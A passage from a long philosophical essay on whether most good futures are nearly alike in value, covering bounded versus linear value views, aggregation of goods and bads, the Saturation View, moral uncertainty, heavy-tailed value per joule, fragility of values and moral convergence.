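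Linear views allow enormous differences between futures, but likely futures could still be practically alike. An ideal Milky Way is worth about 500 billion times as much as an ideal solar system, yet both are worth almost nothing on the scale that matters for gambles. A future reaches 0.5 only if people use a large share of all the galaxies, and use them well. (Moorhouse and MacAskill also think the best uses of resources are far better than nearly all others, which would narrow the target further.)

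Value could also grow faster or slower than resources without ever reaching a limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill set both possibilities aside. If value grows faster, fanaticism gets worse, and people should accept a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. If it grows more slowly, they think the view keeps nearly all the problems of bounded views and adds those of linear ones. But with slow, unlimited growth, a mostly great future can require far fewer resources than it does with linear growth. Suppose value is the logarithm ln(1 + *W*), where *W* is again measured in common-sense utopias and can reach at most 10^22. One utopia then achieves about 1.4% of the attainable value, and an ideal Milky Way, one galaxy out of 20 billion, achieves 53%, enough for a mostly great future. These figures depend on where the curve starts to bend, which is an arbitrary choice here.

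Expected value itself may be a problem for linear views. In *The unexpected value of the future*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson considers views that count all times equally, add up the value of lives, and rank risky options by expected value. He argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution over the future's value that has no average. His best-known example of such a distribution is the Pasadena game, which ends after *n* coin tosses with probability 1/2^*n*. The prize is then 2^*n*/*n*, positive if *n* is odd and negative if *n* is even. The contributions to the average are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, and we can make them add up to any total by changing their order.

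If the future is like that, ordinary expected value theory can't rank any option above any other. We could still use the scale from 0 to 1, because a distribution with no average still has a 99.99th percentile, but nobody could calculate the expected value of survival. Wilkinson thinks a stronger theory of risk may solve the problem. The problem doesn't arise if value has both an upper and a lower limit, because the average of numbers between two fixed limits always exists.

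### What does the limit apply to?

Suppose the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, including any aliens. The universe is much larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite, so it very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations. Let *B* be the wellbeing that exists whatever humanity does, and *h* the amount humanity adds. The value of humanity's contribution is

*f*(*B* + *h*) − *f*(*B*) ≈ *f*′(*B*) × *h*,

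where *f*′(*B*) is the slope of the curve at *B*. The approximation is good when *h* is tiny compared with *B*, because a very short piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. Humanity can't noticeably change the slope, so doubling *h* doubles the value of its contribution.

Suppose *f*(*W*) = *W*/(*W* + 1) and the background is *B* = 1, which puts value halfway to its limit. If humanity can add at most a trillionth of *B*, then adding half as much as it could achieves half the attainable value, to within one part in a trillion. If there is no background and humanity can add up to 100, adding half as much achieves 99% of the attainable value. So a person who accepts a limit on the value of the universe should plan almost exactly like someone with a linear view, unless humanity is nearly alone. A view that ranks worlds by average wellbeing is also nearly linear when the background population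 is enormous, because adding a few happy lives raises the average roughly in proportion to their number.

To keep common-sense utopia close to the best, the limit has to apply to the difference humanity makes. But a view on which humanity's own contribution has sharply diminishing value violates *stochastic dominance*. It can rank an option lower even though that option gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose aliens are equally likely to have produced 0 or 10 units of good, and humanity has two options. It can add 5 units in either case, so that the universe ends up with 5 or 15. Or it can add 16 if the aliens produced nothing and destroy 5 if they produced 10, so that the universe ends up with 16 or 5. The second option is better for the universe, since an even chance of 5 or 16 is better than an even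 chance of 5 or 15. But the first option is better on this view, because a certain gain of 5 counts for more than an even chance of gaining 16 or losing 5.

### Adding goods and bads

Anyone who accepts that drawback must also decide how to count suffering and other bads. *Joint aggregation* subtracts bads from goods and then applies the curve, so that *V* = *f*(*G* − *B*), where *B* now stands for the bads humanity creates. *Separate aggregation* applies a curve to goods and a curve to bads before subtracting, which gives *V* = *f*(*G*) − *f*(*B*) if the two curves are the same.

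Suppose that humanity can produce either 10 units of good and 1 of bad, or 5 units of good and none of bad. If value is linear, the first future is better by 9 to 5, whether goods and bads are aggregated jointly or separately. If value is bounded, the method can change the ranking. With *f*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), joint aggregation applies *f* to good minus bad, so the first future is worth *f*(9) = 0.90 and the second *f*(5) = 0.83. Separate aggregation applies *f* to the good and the bad before subtracting, so the first future is worth 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the second is still worth 0.83. The second future is then better because the first future's five extra units of good add only 0.08, while its one unit of bad subtracts 0.50.

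Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate aggregation the more natural method, but it makes near-best futures very hard to reach. On the earlier curve, common-sense utopia is worth 0.8. If a civilisation fills all 10^22 star systems, and one system is as bad as common-sense utopia is good while the rest are excellent, the goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the bads −0.8. The whole civilisation is then worth 0.2, a quarter of the value of common-sense utopia alone. With ten bad systems, the value falls to 0.024. Any vast civilisation with an ordinary amount of misery would be worth close to zero. Such futures would be similar in value, but only because they would all be about as good as extinction. If suffering also counts for more than happiness, many of them would be worse than extinction.

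Joint aggregation avoids this, because a civilisation can offset its bads with enough goods. But it has what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a "scale tipping" problem. Imagine a million galaxies full of good lives and a million full of equally intense suffering, which cancel out exactly and make the future as good as extinction. Now add one common-sense utopia around one more star. The balance rises from 0 to 1, and the value of the future rises from 0 to 0.8. The two million galaxies contain about 10^18 stars, so a change of about one part in 10^18 has turned a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. It is hard to believe that such a small change could matter so much while all that suffering continues.

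The difficulty extends beyond an exact balance of goods and bads, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. If a civilisation spreads over 10^22 star systems, of which 51% are good and 49% equally bad, joint aggregation gives it practically the maximum value. If the percentages are reversed, its value is either near the lower limit or, if there is no lower limit, about 10^20 times as bad as common-sense utopia is good. On this view, large futures in which goods outweigh bads are about equally valuable, but a small shift that makes the bads outweigh the goods lowers their value enormously.

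A lower limit on the value of a future is hard to defend. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which people use all the resources of the solar system to support a huge number of beings who suffer excruciatingly for very long lives. A technology might prevent this by painlessly ending civilisation first, but would otherwise produce the same hell with ten times as many victims. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, using the technology is an improvement only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. If badness levels off as goodness does, with the smaller hell worth −0.8 and the larger one −0.976, a chance of just over 18% is enough, which seems far too low.

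If value has a low upper limit but no lower limit, the worst that people could do with 10^22 star systems would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Even a minuscule chance of that worst future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. The view on which good futures are easiest to reach may therefore also imply that having no future would be better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a narrow and implausible group of moral views makes mostly great futures easy to reach. The narrowness shouldn't count for much, because the number of ways to write down a theory is little evidence of whether it is true. Someone who is very sure that common-sense utopia has most of the value anyone could want may accept a strange result about balanced galaxies to keep that view. But they would have to accept more than the original intuition suggested, including a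 limit on humanity's own contribution, joint aggregation, and either a limit on how bad things can be or a willingness to think extinction preferable.

### The Saturation View

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft paper that MacAskill wrote from joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, proposes an upper limit on value, derived from the value of variety. It compares two equally large worlds. In one, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person in the first. Nearly all existing theories of population ethics rank the world of copies higher, since it has more total wellbeing, a higher average and perfect equality. MacAskill finds this implausible and concludes that variety is valuable in itself.

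He pictures the possible types of experience as a landscape, with similar types close together. A good experience lights up its own spot and a small area around it. More experiences of similar types make the area brighter, but each adds less than the one before, up to a maximum. The value of a world is the total light from good experiences minus the total light from bad ones:

*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) *L*⁺(*s*) d*s* − ∫ *C*(*s*) *L*⁻(*s*) d*s*.

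At each spot *s* in the landscape, *L*⁺(*s*) and *L*⁻(*s*) are the brightness from good and bad experiences, each between 0 and 1, and *C*(*s*) is the most value available. The sum of *C* over the landscape is finite, so value has an upper and a lower limit. In a toy version with nine cells, copies of one life can't bring the value above 6, however many there are, but a varied world can get as close to 9 as we like.

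In one way, this makes near-best futures easier to achieve than they are on a linear view. Once a civilisation has lit up most of the landscape, more galaxies add little, so it doesn't need to use almost all the resources available to it. But MacAskill's preferred version also includes "tiny reach", meaning that each experience lights up only a very small part of the landscape. He thinks that getting close to the limit would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If the number is one trillion trillion, the hundred billion people of common-sense utopia would need ten trillion experiences each, with no overlap. At one new experience a second, that would take each person over 300,000 years, and many of the experiences may be impossible for anything like a human brain.

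MacAskill also prefers a curve that stays almost straight until there are a great many near-copies, which makes the view much like total utilitarianism in ordinary worlds. So the Saturation View has a limit but gives little support to the claim that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as things can get. It also requires variety, since a civilisation can miss most of the available value by filling space with the same excellent life.

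The view is less sensitive to small amounts of suffering than separate aggregation with a low limit. A miserable star system would cover only a small part of the range of possible bad experiences, so it need not wipe out most of a civilisation's value. But suffering saturates too, so once a particular kind of torture is common enough, one more victim makes the world hardly any worse. Forethought's draft calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and MacAskill regards such difficulties with very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view. Letting bads add up without limit would avoid cheap suffering, but it would bring back fanaticism about preventing tiny chances of ever greater suffering.

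In a comment on MacAskill's forum post *The Saturation View* (2026), Tobias Häberli objects that, on this view, a deeply happy life could add almost nothing to the world because distant aliens have already had similar experiences. Torture is no less bad for the victim because it has happened before. Another commenter, Paolo Lammens, thinks the intuition about variety counts boredom twice. We imagine that people in a world of copies would be bored, but the level of wellbeing assumed in the example already accounts for any boredom. If Lammens is right, the view loses its main independent reason for an upper limit. MacAskill anticipates this objection, arguing that most of us would want varied experiences in a very long life even if repetition never bored us. That is some evidence for his side, though it is hard to imagine endless repetition without also imagining boredom.

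### What people think about larger populations

The case for a low limit started from an intuition, so it matters what non-philosophers think. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. People preferred populations with more total wellbeing, but also those with a higher average. They thought that creating happy people was good, and that a population needed more happy than unhappy members to be good overall.

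Participants gave some answers that are hard to accept, such as judging it better to add suffering people to an already miserable world if that raised average welfare. Prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the higher total. Stijn Bruers, an evaluator in the *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, had only weak confidence in the finding that people see adding a happy person as good, because he expects the answers to depend on which populations people can choose between.

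In an earlier experiment, the economist Dean Spears asked participants to rank populations of "10 billion" and "many more" people. Caviola and colleagues report that 46% thought the larger population was better when everyone had an excellent life. The rest may think that size doesn't matter, or that ten billion excellent lives are already about enough. The 46% could hold either a linear view or one of the bounded views above, since even on the bounded views a larger population of excellent lives is always at least slightly better. To tell the curves apart, researchers would have to ask how much better a larger population is, for example by offering gambles.

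In a pilot study that Caviola and colleagues describe, Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All of them refused, and all but one said that no number of people enjoying the pleasure would be enough. This fits separate aggregation better than joint aggregation, on which enough pleasure should outweigh a minute of pain. But the sample is very small, and people can refuse to hurt someone without judging that doing so would make the world worse.

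### Uncertainty between moral views

Most people who think about these questions will remain unsure which view is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this uncertainty with three utilitarian views, giving each a probability of one third. The first four rows of the table show their invented values, and the last two show the expected values of two options they describe. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of a best feasible future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of a best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia, which is given the value of the worst feasible future.

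| | No limits | Limits above and below | Limit above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Safety-focused option | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused option | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999 |

The obvious way to combine the views is to average each row. Common-sense utopia then averages (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53, as Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate. It counts as mostly great even though it has almost no value on one of the three views. The safety-focused option also averages 0.53, while the upside-focused option averages −333 because of its chance of dystopia. That chance would have to be below about one in 20,000 for the upside-focused option to have the higher average.

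But averaging assumes that the difference in value between extinction and a best feasible future is equally important on all three views. That was only a convention for writing the numbers down. We could instead rescale each view's column so that some other difference is the same size on all three, and then average. The next table shows the results. Each row has its own unit, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

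| What has the same size on all three views | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best feasible future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to best feasible future | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Worst feasible future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Extinction to common-sense utopia | 134 | 1,267 |
| Matching the views in pairs | 167 | 1,667 |

The upside-focused option wins in every row but the first. The last row follows an argument by Moorhouse and MacAskill. It is natural to assume that a given amount of suffering is equally bad on the view with no limits and the view with only an upper limit, because bads add up without limit on both. A best feasible future should be equally good on the two views with an upper limit, because they treat good futures in the same way. If we accept both comparisons, a best feasible future is 10,000 times as good on the view with no limits as on the others,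 so that view almost entirely determines which option wins.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against using the best or worst feasible future as a fixed point. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. If we hold the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future constant, then in any decision about outcomes of a familiar size, that discovery should have cut the weight of a linear view to less than a billionth of what it had been. It would be strange for a view on which value grows in proportion to resources to lose weight because more resources turned out to be available.

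They find it more plausible to give every view the same variance, a measure of how much the values a view assigns to a fixed set of possible outcomes differ. Under their assumptions, the safety-focused option is then only slightly better than the other. Both this method and the matching in pairs give a best feasible future more weight on the linear view than on the bounded ones, so the linear view has most of the influence when comparing futures better than extinction. People who are unsure which view is right should then act as if good futures differ greatly in value, even if they think value probably has a low limit.

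This conclusion raises a worry about fanaticism. If a view gets more influence because more is at stake if it is true, then a more extreme view that is only slightly less probable will get even more influence, and so on without end. *Beyond Existential Risk* raises this problem for related methods and warns that they can leave the combined expected value undefined, as in the St Petersburg game. Many people look for a bounded view so that tiny chances of enormous value won't determine their decisions, and they have little reason to accept a method of comparison that gives those chances that influence again.

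Uncertainty also weakens Dichotomy, the claim that futures fall into one cluster near zero and another near some high value. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views. On the first, value has a low limit, and every surviving future is worth about 1. On the second, value grows linearly with resources, and surviving futures range evenly from 0 to 1. In the combined forecast for surviving futures, half of the probability is near 1 and the other half is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecast with two clusters generally loses them when it is mixed with one that doesn't have them.

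*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this argument is incomplete, because the result depends on how the two views are compared. If a best feasible future were a hundred times as good on the bounded view as on the linear one, the linear view's futures would all lie between 0 and 0.01 on the common scale, and the two clusters would return. The paper considers five ways of comparing views, and none of them makes the best future better if value has a reasonably low limit than if it has none. Two methods assign the same values on both views to the best future and to either the worst future or an outcome of zero value, so the best future is equally good on both. On the other three methods, the best future is worse on the bounded view, at least if the worst futures on that view are further from zero than the best.

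Matching the views in pairs does not restore the two clusters either. Every good future on a bounded view then lies within the bottom ten-thousandth of the linear view's range. With even odds between the two views, half of the probability for surviving futures falls on values close to zero, and the other half is still spread evenly up to the top of the range.

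## Are most uses of resources worth little beside the best ones?

A civilisation that settled every galaxy within reach could still miss out on almost all the value available to it by using its resources for the wrong things. On a linear view, if it gets a millionth of the possible value from each unit of resources, such as a joule of energy, its future is worth a millionth of what it could have been.

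Moorhouse and MacAskill think such gaps are likely. On a linear view, one arrangement of matter gives the most value per unit of resources, and a best possible future would contain as many copies of it as people could make. That arrangement might be a planet with a history lasting an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They argue that value per unit of resources is probably *heavy-tailed* across the uses people are likely to choose, meaning that a few uses are far better than typical ones. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers are also heavy-tailed, while human height is not, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

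Those comparisons are weak evidence about value. Wealth earns more wealth, and researchers tend to cite papers that others have cited, so small leads can grow into enormous ones. It isn't obvious that any similar process makes good experiences better. Global health programmes are a closer comparison, because some do far more good per dollar than others. But a civilisation with mature technology would presumably have dropped the inefficient methods.

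### Pleasure per joule

Hedonism, the view that only the quality of experience matters, provides the clearest case for a huge gap. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Carl Shulman (2012) pointed out that life on Earth uses a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy, that animal nervous systems use even less, and that very efficient computers could run the same nervous systems on much less energy. Engineers could also design conscious software to feel as much pleasure as possible per joule. Shulman called hardware running such software *hedonium*, and its counterpart for pain *dolorium*.

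If a civilisation spends *E*₊ joules on hedonium and *E*₋ joules on dolorium, its net pleasure is approximately

*H* × *E*₊ − *D* × *E*₋,

where *H* is the pleasure per joule of hedonium and *D* is the pain per joule of dolorium. The formula leaves everyone else out, because Shulman thought that ordinary humans and animals would be negligible in the total. Suppose hedonium yields a thousand times as much pleasure per joule as an ordinary happy society. A civilisation that gives hedonium 1% of its energy then gets about ten times as much pleasure from it as from everything else it does. It still achieves only about 1.1% of what it could have achieved with hedonium alone.

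Shulman assumed by default that *H* = *D*. In humans, the pain of a deadly injury may exceed the pleasure of an orgasm, because dying reduces reproductive success far more than one sexual act increases it, but designers of artificial minds wouldn't have to copy that imbalance. In the comments, Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasure may be harder to produce than pain. Shulman replied that evolution had tied pain to damage and that artificial minds need not preserve the connection. If *H* and *D* are equal, the otherwise happy civilisation in the example above would be about as good as extinction if it spent 0.1% of its energy on dolorium and none on hedonium.

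Part of the gap that Shulman described would exist without special pleasures, because a society of ordinary happy people living on efficient computers would also get far more out of the Sun than we do. The rest depends on a tailor-made mind producing much more value per joule than a person, and Shulman gave no figure for that.

Simon Knutsson (2017), in a reply to Shulman, doubts that such figures mean anything yet. He compares the question to asking whether a joule can produce more units of fear or more units of pride, when nobody has defined a unit of either. One proposal is to count just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes in pleasure that someone can detect. But a machine could have a great many of these without feeling anything very intense, so maximising them might seem like cheating. Knutsson adds that the largest total need not involve the greatest intensity, since hedonium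 might consist of vast numbers of mild pleasures. His objection weakens an exact equality such as *H* = *D* more than it weakens the looser claim that some experiences are much better than others, which people can express through the trades they would make.

Magnus Vinding, in a 2022 essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, cites Epicurean views on which pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent. If so, a perfectly contented mind is already as well off as any mind can be, and the only advantage hedonium could have is producing contentment with fewer resources.

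### Evidence from extreme experiences

Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky, describing his epilepsy, thought that a few seconds of bliss could be worth ten years of life. If Russell meant giving up forty years for four hours, the ecstasy was about 90,000 times as good per hour as the life he would have given up. If Dostoevsky meant five seconds, his ratio is over 60 million. A brain's energy use changes fairly little with mood, so the ratio of value per hour between two of a person's experiences is roughly the ratio of value per joule.

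Moorhouse and MacAskill, who quote both men, suspect that they were exaggerating and doubt that either would have chosen to die ten years earlier. Even if the men were sincere, the ratios would be hard to interpret. If the good and bad hours of ordinary life nearly cancel out, the average hour is worth close to nothing, and even a moderate pleasure is worth an enormous multiple of it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Many gave much higher ratios. These answers would be very surprising if the tail were light. If intensities followed an exponential distribution, a standard light-tailed curve, and each person had had a thousand experiences, the top one would be at least twice as intense as the next for only about one person in 500. Under a power law,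 where the chance of exceeding an intensity *x* falls as 1/*x*^α, that proportion of people is 1/2^α. It is above one half only if α is below 1, and a distribution with a tail that heavy has an infinite average unless something cuts the tail off.

The survey can't support such a strong conclusion, because its answers also depend on how people use numbers. "Twice as intense" may mean little more than "clearly more intense" to someone who has never had to measure a feeling. Intense experiences also aren't necessarily valuable. Even a heavy tail among human experiences wouldn't show how far the tail extends in other kinds of mind.

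Research on perception suggests a light tail. Perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so a thousandfold increase adds only about ten times as much to the sensation as a doubling does. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions some evidence that pleasant feelings follow a similar law, but says it might hold only within one kind of experience. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either is vastly better than eating ice cream.

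The paper also tests the claim with a choice between ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and three days of the best experience possible for any being, followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so preferring the first option implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best you have known. Most people would probably choose the first, which counts against the largest ratios, though people are poor judges of experiences they can't imagine. The comparison also starts from the best of human life, and an experience a few hundred times better than that could be many thousands of times better than an ordinary afternoon.

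The number of possible minds is the hardest consideration to assess. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that Russell and Dostoevsky had very similar brains, and larger or more interconnected minds might feel things no human can. But a large number of possibilities guarantees that the best one is extreme only if the distribution already has a heavy tail. The best of a million random draws from an exponential distribution is about 14 times the average, and the best of a trillion is only about 28 times. Under a power law with α = 2, the figures are roughly 900 and 900,000 times. So the number of possible minds can magnify the effect of a heavy tail, but it isn't an independent reason to believe the tail is heavy.

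### How far ahead must the best be?

*Beyond Existential Risk* calls the claim "Extremity of the Best" and defines it exactly. The definition starts with a probability distribution for how efficiently people will turn resources into value, assuming humanity doesn't die out soon. It then excludes uses with zero or negative value and uses at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile. The claim is that the average efficiency of the remaining uses is less than a thousandth of the average among uses at least 90% as efficient as the very best.

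A heavy tail doesn't guarantee this. Suppose efficiency is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that physical limits cut it off at the one-in-a-million level. The best uses are then about 70 times as good as the average of the rest if the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, about 400 times as good if it is 1.5, and about 2,000 times as good if it is 2. Only the last case meets the definition, and evidence about human pleasures is far too imprecise to tell the three apart.

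The true distribution would also be less tidy than these curves. Some uses of resources produce suffering, so efficiency can be negative. Efficiency probably has a ceiling, because a joule can power only a limited amount of computation. The distribution should have extra probability at the top, since some people will try to do as much good as they can, and a little extra at the bottom, since some may try to do harm.

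*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends agnosticism about the claim, even for hedonists. We have even less evidence for judging it under other theories of wellbeing. If a being wants some wonderful life far more than the best life a human could have today, the wonderful life may satisfy it vastly more than it would satisfy us, or the human life may just satisfy it less than it would satisfy us. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. I find agnosticism more convincing than Moorhouse and MacAskill's greater confidence, because their best evidence is people's descriptions of their own feelings.

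Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that someone who is unsure whether the tail is heavy should expect a heavy tail. With a 10% credence in a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are still at least a tenth as probable as they would be if that distribution were certain, which is far more probable than a light tail allows. This works if value is measured in the same unit under both hypotheses. But, as *Beyond Existential Risk* objects, it leads to the same fanaticism as some ways of comparing moral views, since ever more extreme hypotheses about the best use would dominate in turn.

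### Alike near zero

If the value of different uses of resources has a tail this heavy, ordinary human-directed futures are all worth nearly the same, even though the best future is worth far more. Suppose two peaceful civilisations have settled the same enormous territory and neither produces whatever is best, but one is twice as good as the other. If the best use of resources is a hundred thousand times as good as what the worse civilisation does, their futures are worth 0.00001 and 0.00002, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 1. Anything their people might argue about, from laws to art, changes the value only in the fifth decimal place.

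If most uses of resources are worth little beside the best ones, that would support Dichotomy. Ordinary futures would fall in the cluster near zero, and futures devoted to the best use would fall in the other cluster. But *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that resources may be divided among groups, so a future in which a third of them go to the best use would be worth about a third of the maximum.

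Bounded views avoid the consequence in a different way. On these views, a civilisation that uses its resources inefficiently can make up for it by using more of them, provided it doesn't produce many bads.

For typical futures to be worth close to zero, the best use also has to be rare, but not too rare. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile, so if the chance that people devote most resources to the best use is below one in ten thousand, futures where they do so have values above 1. A more ordinary future then has the value 1, and typical futures may no longer be near zero. The same chance determines how much typical futures contribute to the expected value of survival. Suppose a future devoted to the best use is 100,000 times as good as a typical one. It contributes about 99% of that expected value if its probability is one in a thousand, but only about 1% if its probability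 is one in ten million.

Hedonic Treader, a commenter on Shulman's post, suggests that there may be little hedonium anywhere, because if settlers compete without much coordination, those who use their resources to reproduce will displace those who use them for pleasure. The commenter also expects hedonium and dolorium to occur together, because rivals could extort resources from powerful hedonists by threatening to create pain.

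### Slightly wrong values

People might also aim for the best use of resources and narrowly miss it. In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argued that a civilisation could lose nearly everything by leaving out one part of what matters. He was writing about AI systems that might direct the future, and he claimed that the future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it was shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality. He didn't object to strange futures full of beings whose lives we couldn't understand, but he expected a future without those goals to be dull.

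Each of Yudkowsky's examples is a mind that lacks one thing humans have. A mind without boredom might replay a single optimised experience until the end of time. A mind that valued feelings, but not what they are about, might feel that it had made a discovery or found the perfect lover when it had done neither. A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky allowed that some losses would be less destructive. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the top three qualities whose loss would destroy most of the expected value of the future. He thought we might even want to be friends with aliens that had evolved just those few qualities. This is encouraging for human-directed futures, since most people would want to keep all three.

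Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, reconstructs the reasoning behind the general claim. Two sets of values can agree closely about familiar options and still disagree about extreme ones. Someone who searches a huge range of possibilities for the best option by slightly wrong values will end up among the extreme options, where the agreement may have broken down. The result could then be no better, by the right values, than an option chosen at random, and most random arrangements of matter are worthless. (Researchers call this *extremal Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it their target.)

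The size of the loss depends on the tail of the distribution of value. Suppose two people score a million possible uses of resources, each person's scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between the two people's scores is 0.9. If value is the score, measured from the average, then one person's favourite typically gives the other about 90% of the value of their own favourite. The table shows what happens if value is lognormal instead, so that the score is its logarithm.

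| Standard deviation of the logarithm of value | Best of a million options | Best of a trillion options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 24% |
| 5 | 9% | 3% |

With a heavy tail, a small disagreement and a wide search can therefore produce a large loss, although value declines gradually rather than collapsing. For value to collapse, the correlation would have to vanish among extreme options, and Carlsmith concedes that the reasoning for this isn't airtight. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular ways of being slightly different. Deleting consciousness from a list of values removes only one item, but it isn't a small change, so it tells us little about the effect of valuing friendship 5% too much.

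### Other people's ideal futures

Carlsmith is mainly interested in whether this reasoning would count against other humans too. The usual example of an AI system with the wrong values is one that turns the universe into paperclips. Carlsmith asks whether people would be "paperclippers" relative to each other if each could work out their values fully and then remake the universe to fit those values.

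Carlsmith's evidence includes several friends who would accept endless repetition of an optimal experience, or bliss inside a machine with no contact with reality, both among the futures that Yudkowsky considered worthless. Carlsmith also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who notes that nearly all moral systems tell us to give to charity and not to steal from the poor, because people built them to fit the same ordinary cases. Alexander jokes that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have us singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

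Carlsmith uses classical and negative utilitarians as an example of people who think alike but would pursue opposite extremes, with one group seeking bliss and the other nothingness. A negative utilitarian, who cares only about preventing suffering, would have little objection to a universe of pure bliss, but a classical utilitarian would see no value in an empty one. Carlsmith also imagines hedonists splitting into camps with slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure, each of which might consider the others' hedonium nearly worthless. And many people care most about themselves and their own families, so they would want different futures even if they agreed about what makes a life good.

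Taken to its limit, this distrust has absurd results. If any difference in values ruins the future, I can trust nobody but myself to direct it, and I can't even trust the person I will be after reading another book. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this view or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many humans would create a future that is a nice place to live and far better than one full of paperclips. He also calls the claim that people's values would converge if they reflected an undefended empirical hypothesis, so his optimism about humans is mostly a judgement about particular cases.

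A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that if powerful beings with different values made the world worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, which seems false. A world of eight billion people is probably no worse for each of them than a world of 800 million, even though each has less relative power. This is a good reply to anyone who fears every newcomer with different values, but it is less relevant to Carlsmith's thought experiment, in which one person remakes everything and nobody else has any power left.

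If human values are fragile relative to each other, people could agree that most human-directed futures are nearly worthless but disagree about which ones are the exceptions. Suppose ten thousand sets of values are equally likely to prevail, and each would produce a future that is worthless by the standards of the others. Everyone would then see a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a near-best future, but people with different values would have different futures in mind.

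### A hundred-thousandth of the best

All these numbers are relative to the best feasible future. As Moorhouse warns in the *Better Futures* discussion thread, a future with a hundred-thousandth of that value could still be far better than the world today. Suppose scientists discover a use of resources ten times as good as the best one known, and people are likely enough to adopt it that it raises the top of the scale. Every other future's score would then fall by 90%, although nobody in those futures would be worse off.

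Such a low score implies that we should take fanatical gambles. Anyone who rejects those gambles has a reason to doubt either the linear view or the claim that the best uses of resources are worth so much more than most others.

A low score matters less when the best future isn't at stake. Suppose people can't affect the chance of a best feasible future, but can choose between a future worth 0.00001 and one worth 0.00002. Moving from the first to the second is as great an improvement as moving from extinction, worth 0, to the first. A gamble with a 60% chance of the second future and a 40% chance of extinction is also better than the first future for certain. The difference between the two futures is small only compared with what people could gain by making the best future more likely.

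## Would human societies come to share the same values?

If human values are fragile relative to each other, nearly everyone should expect the future to disappoint them. But people argue, learn and change their minds, and given enough time they might all come to share the same values. Human-directed futures would then be much alike, and it would matter far less who was in charge at the beginning.

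Bostrom suggested something like this convergence in 2013, in support of his idea that futures tend to be either very good or very bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes his remark that many "sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track", and takes it to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve about 1% of the possible value is also good enough to reach about 90%. The paper compares this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while the rest escape, leaving none in between.

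Convergence is appealing partly because moral progress could be too slow for anyone to notice and still bring a civilisation close to a best feasible future. If a best feasible future is worth 1, a civilisation that starts at 0.01 and closes a hundredth of the remaining gap every century would reach 0.9 after about 23,000 years. If it closed only a thousandth of the gap each century, it would need about 230,000 years, which is still very little in a future that could last billions.

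Convergence leads to a good future only if societies converge on something good. If the same process draws civilisations towards a society worth 0.3, they will reach it just as surely and then stop improving. *Beyond Existential Risk* also mentions that cultural evolution might push every surviving society into a single form that is far from ideal. Human-directed futures would then be similar in value because they all fell short in the same way.

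### Aiming at whatever is best

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) sets out what has to happen for nearly all futures to approach the best one. Most people with power must come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good, and they must want to act on it because they want to promote whatever is in fact good, which philosophers call promoting the good *de dicto*.

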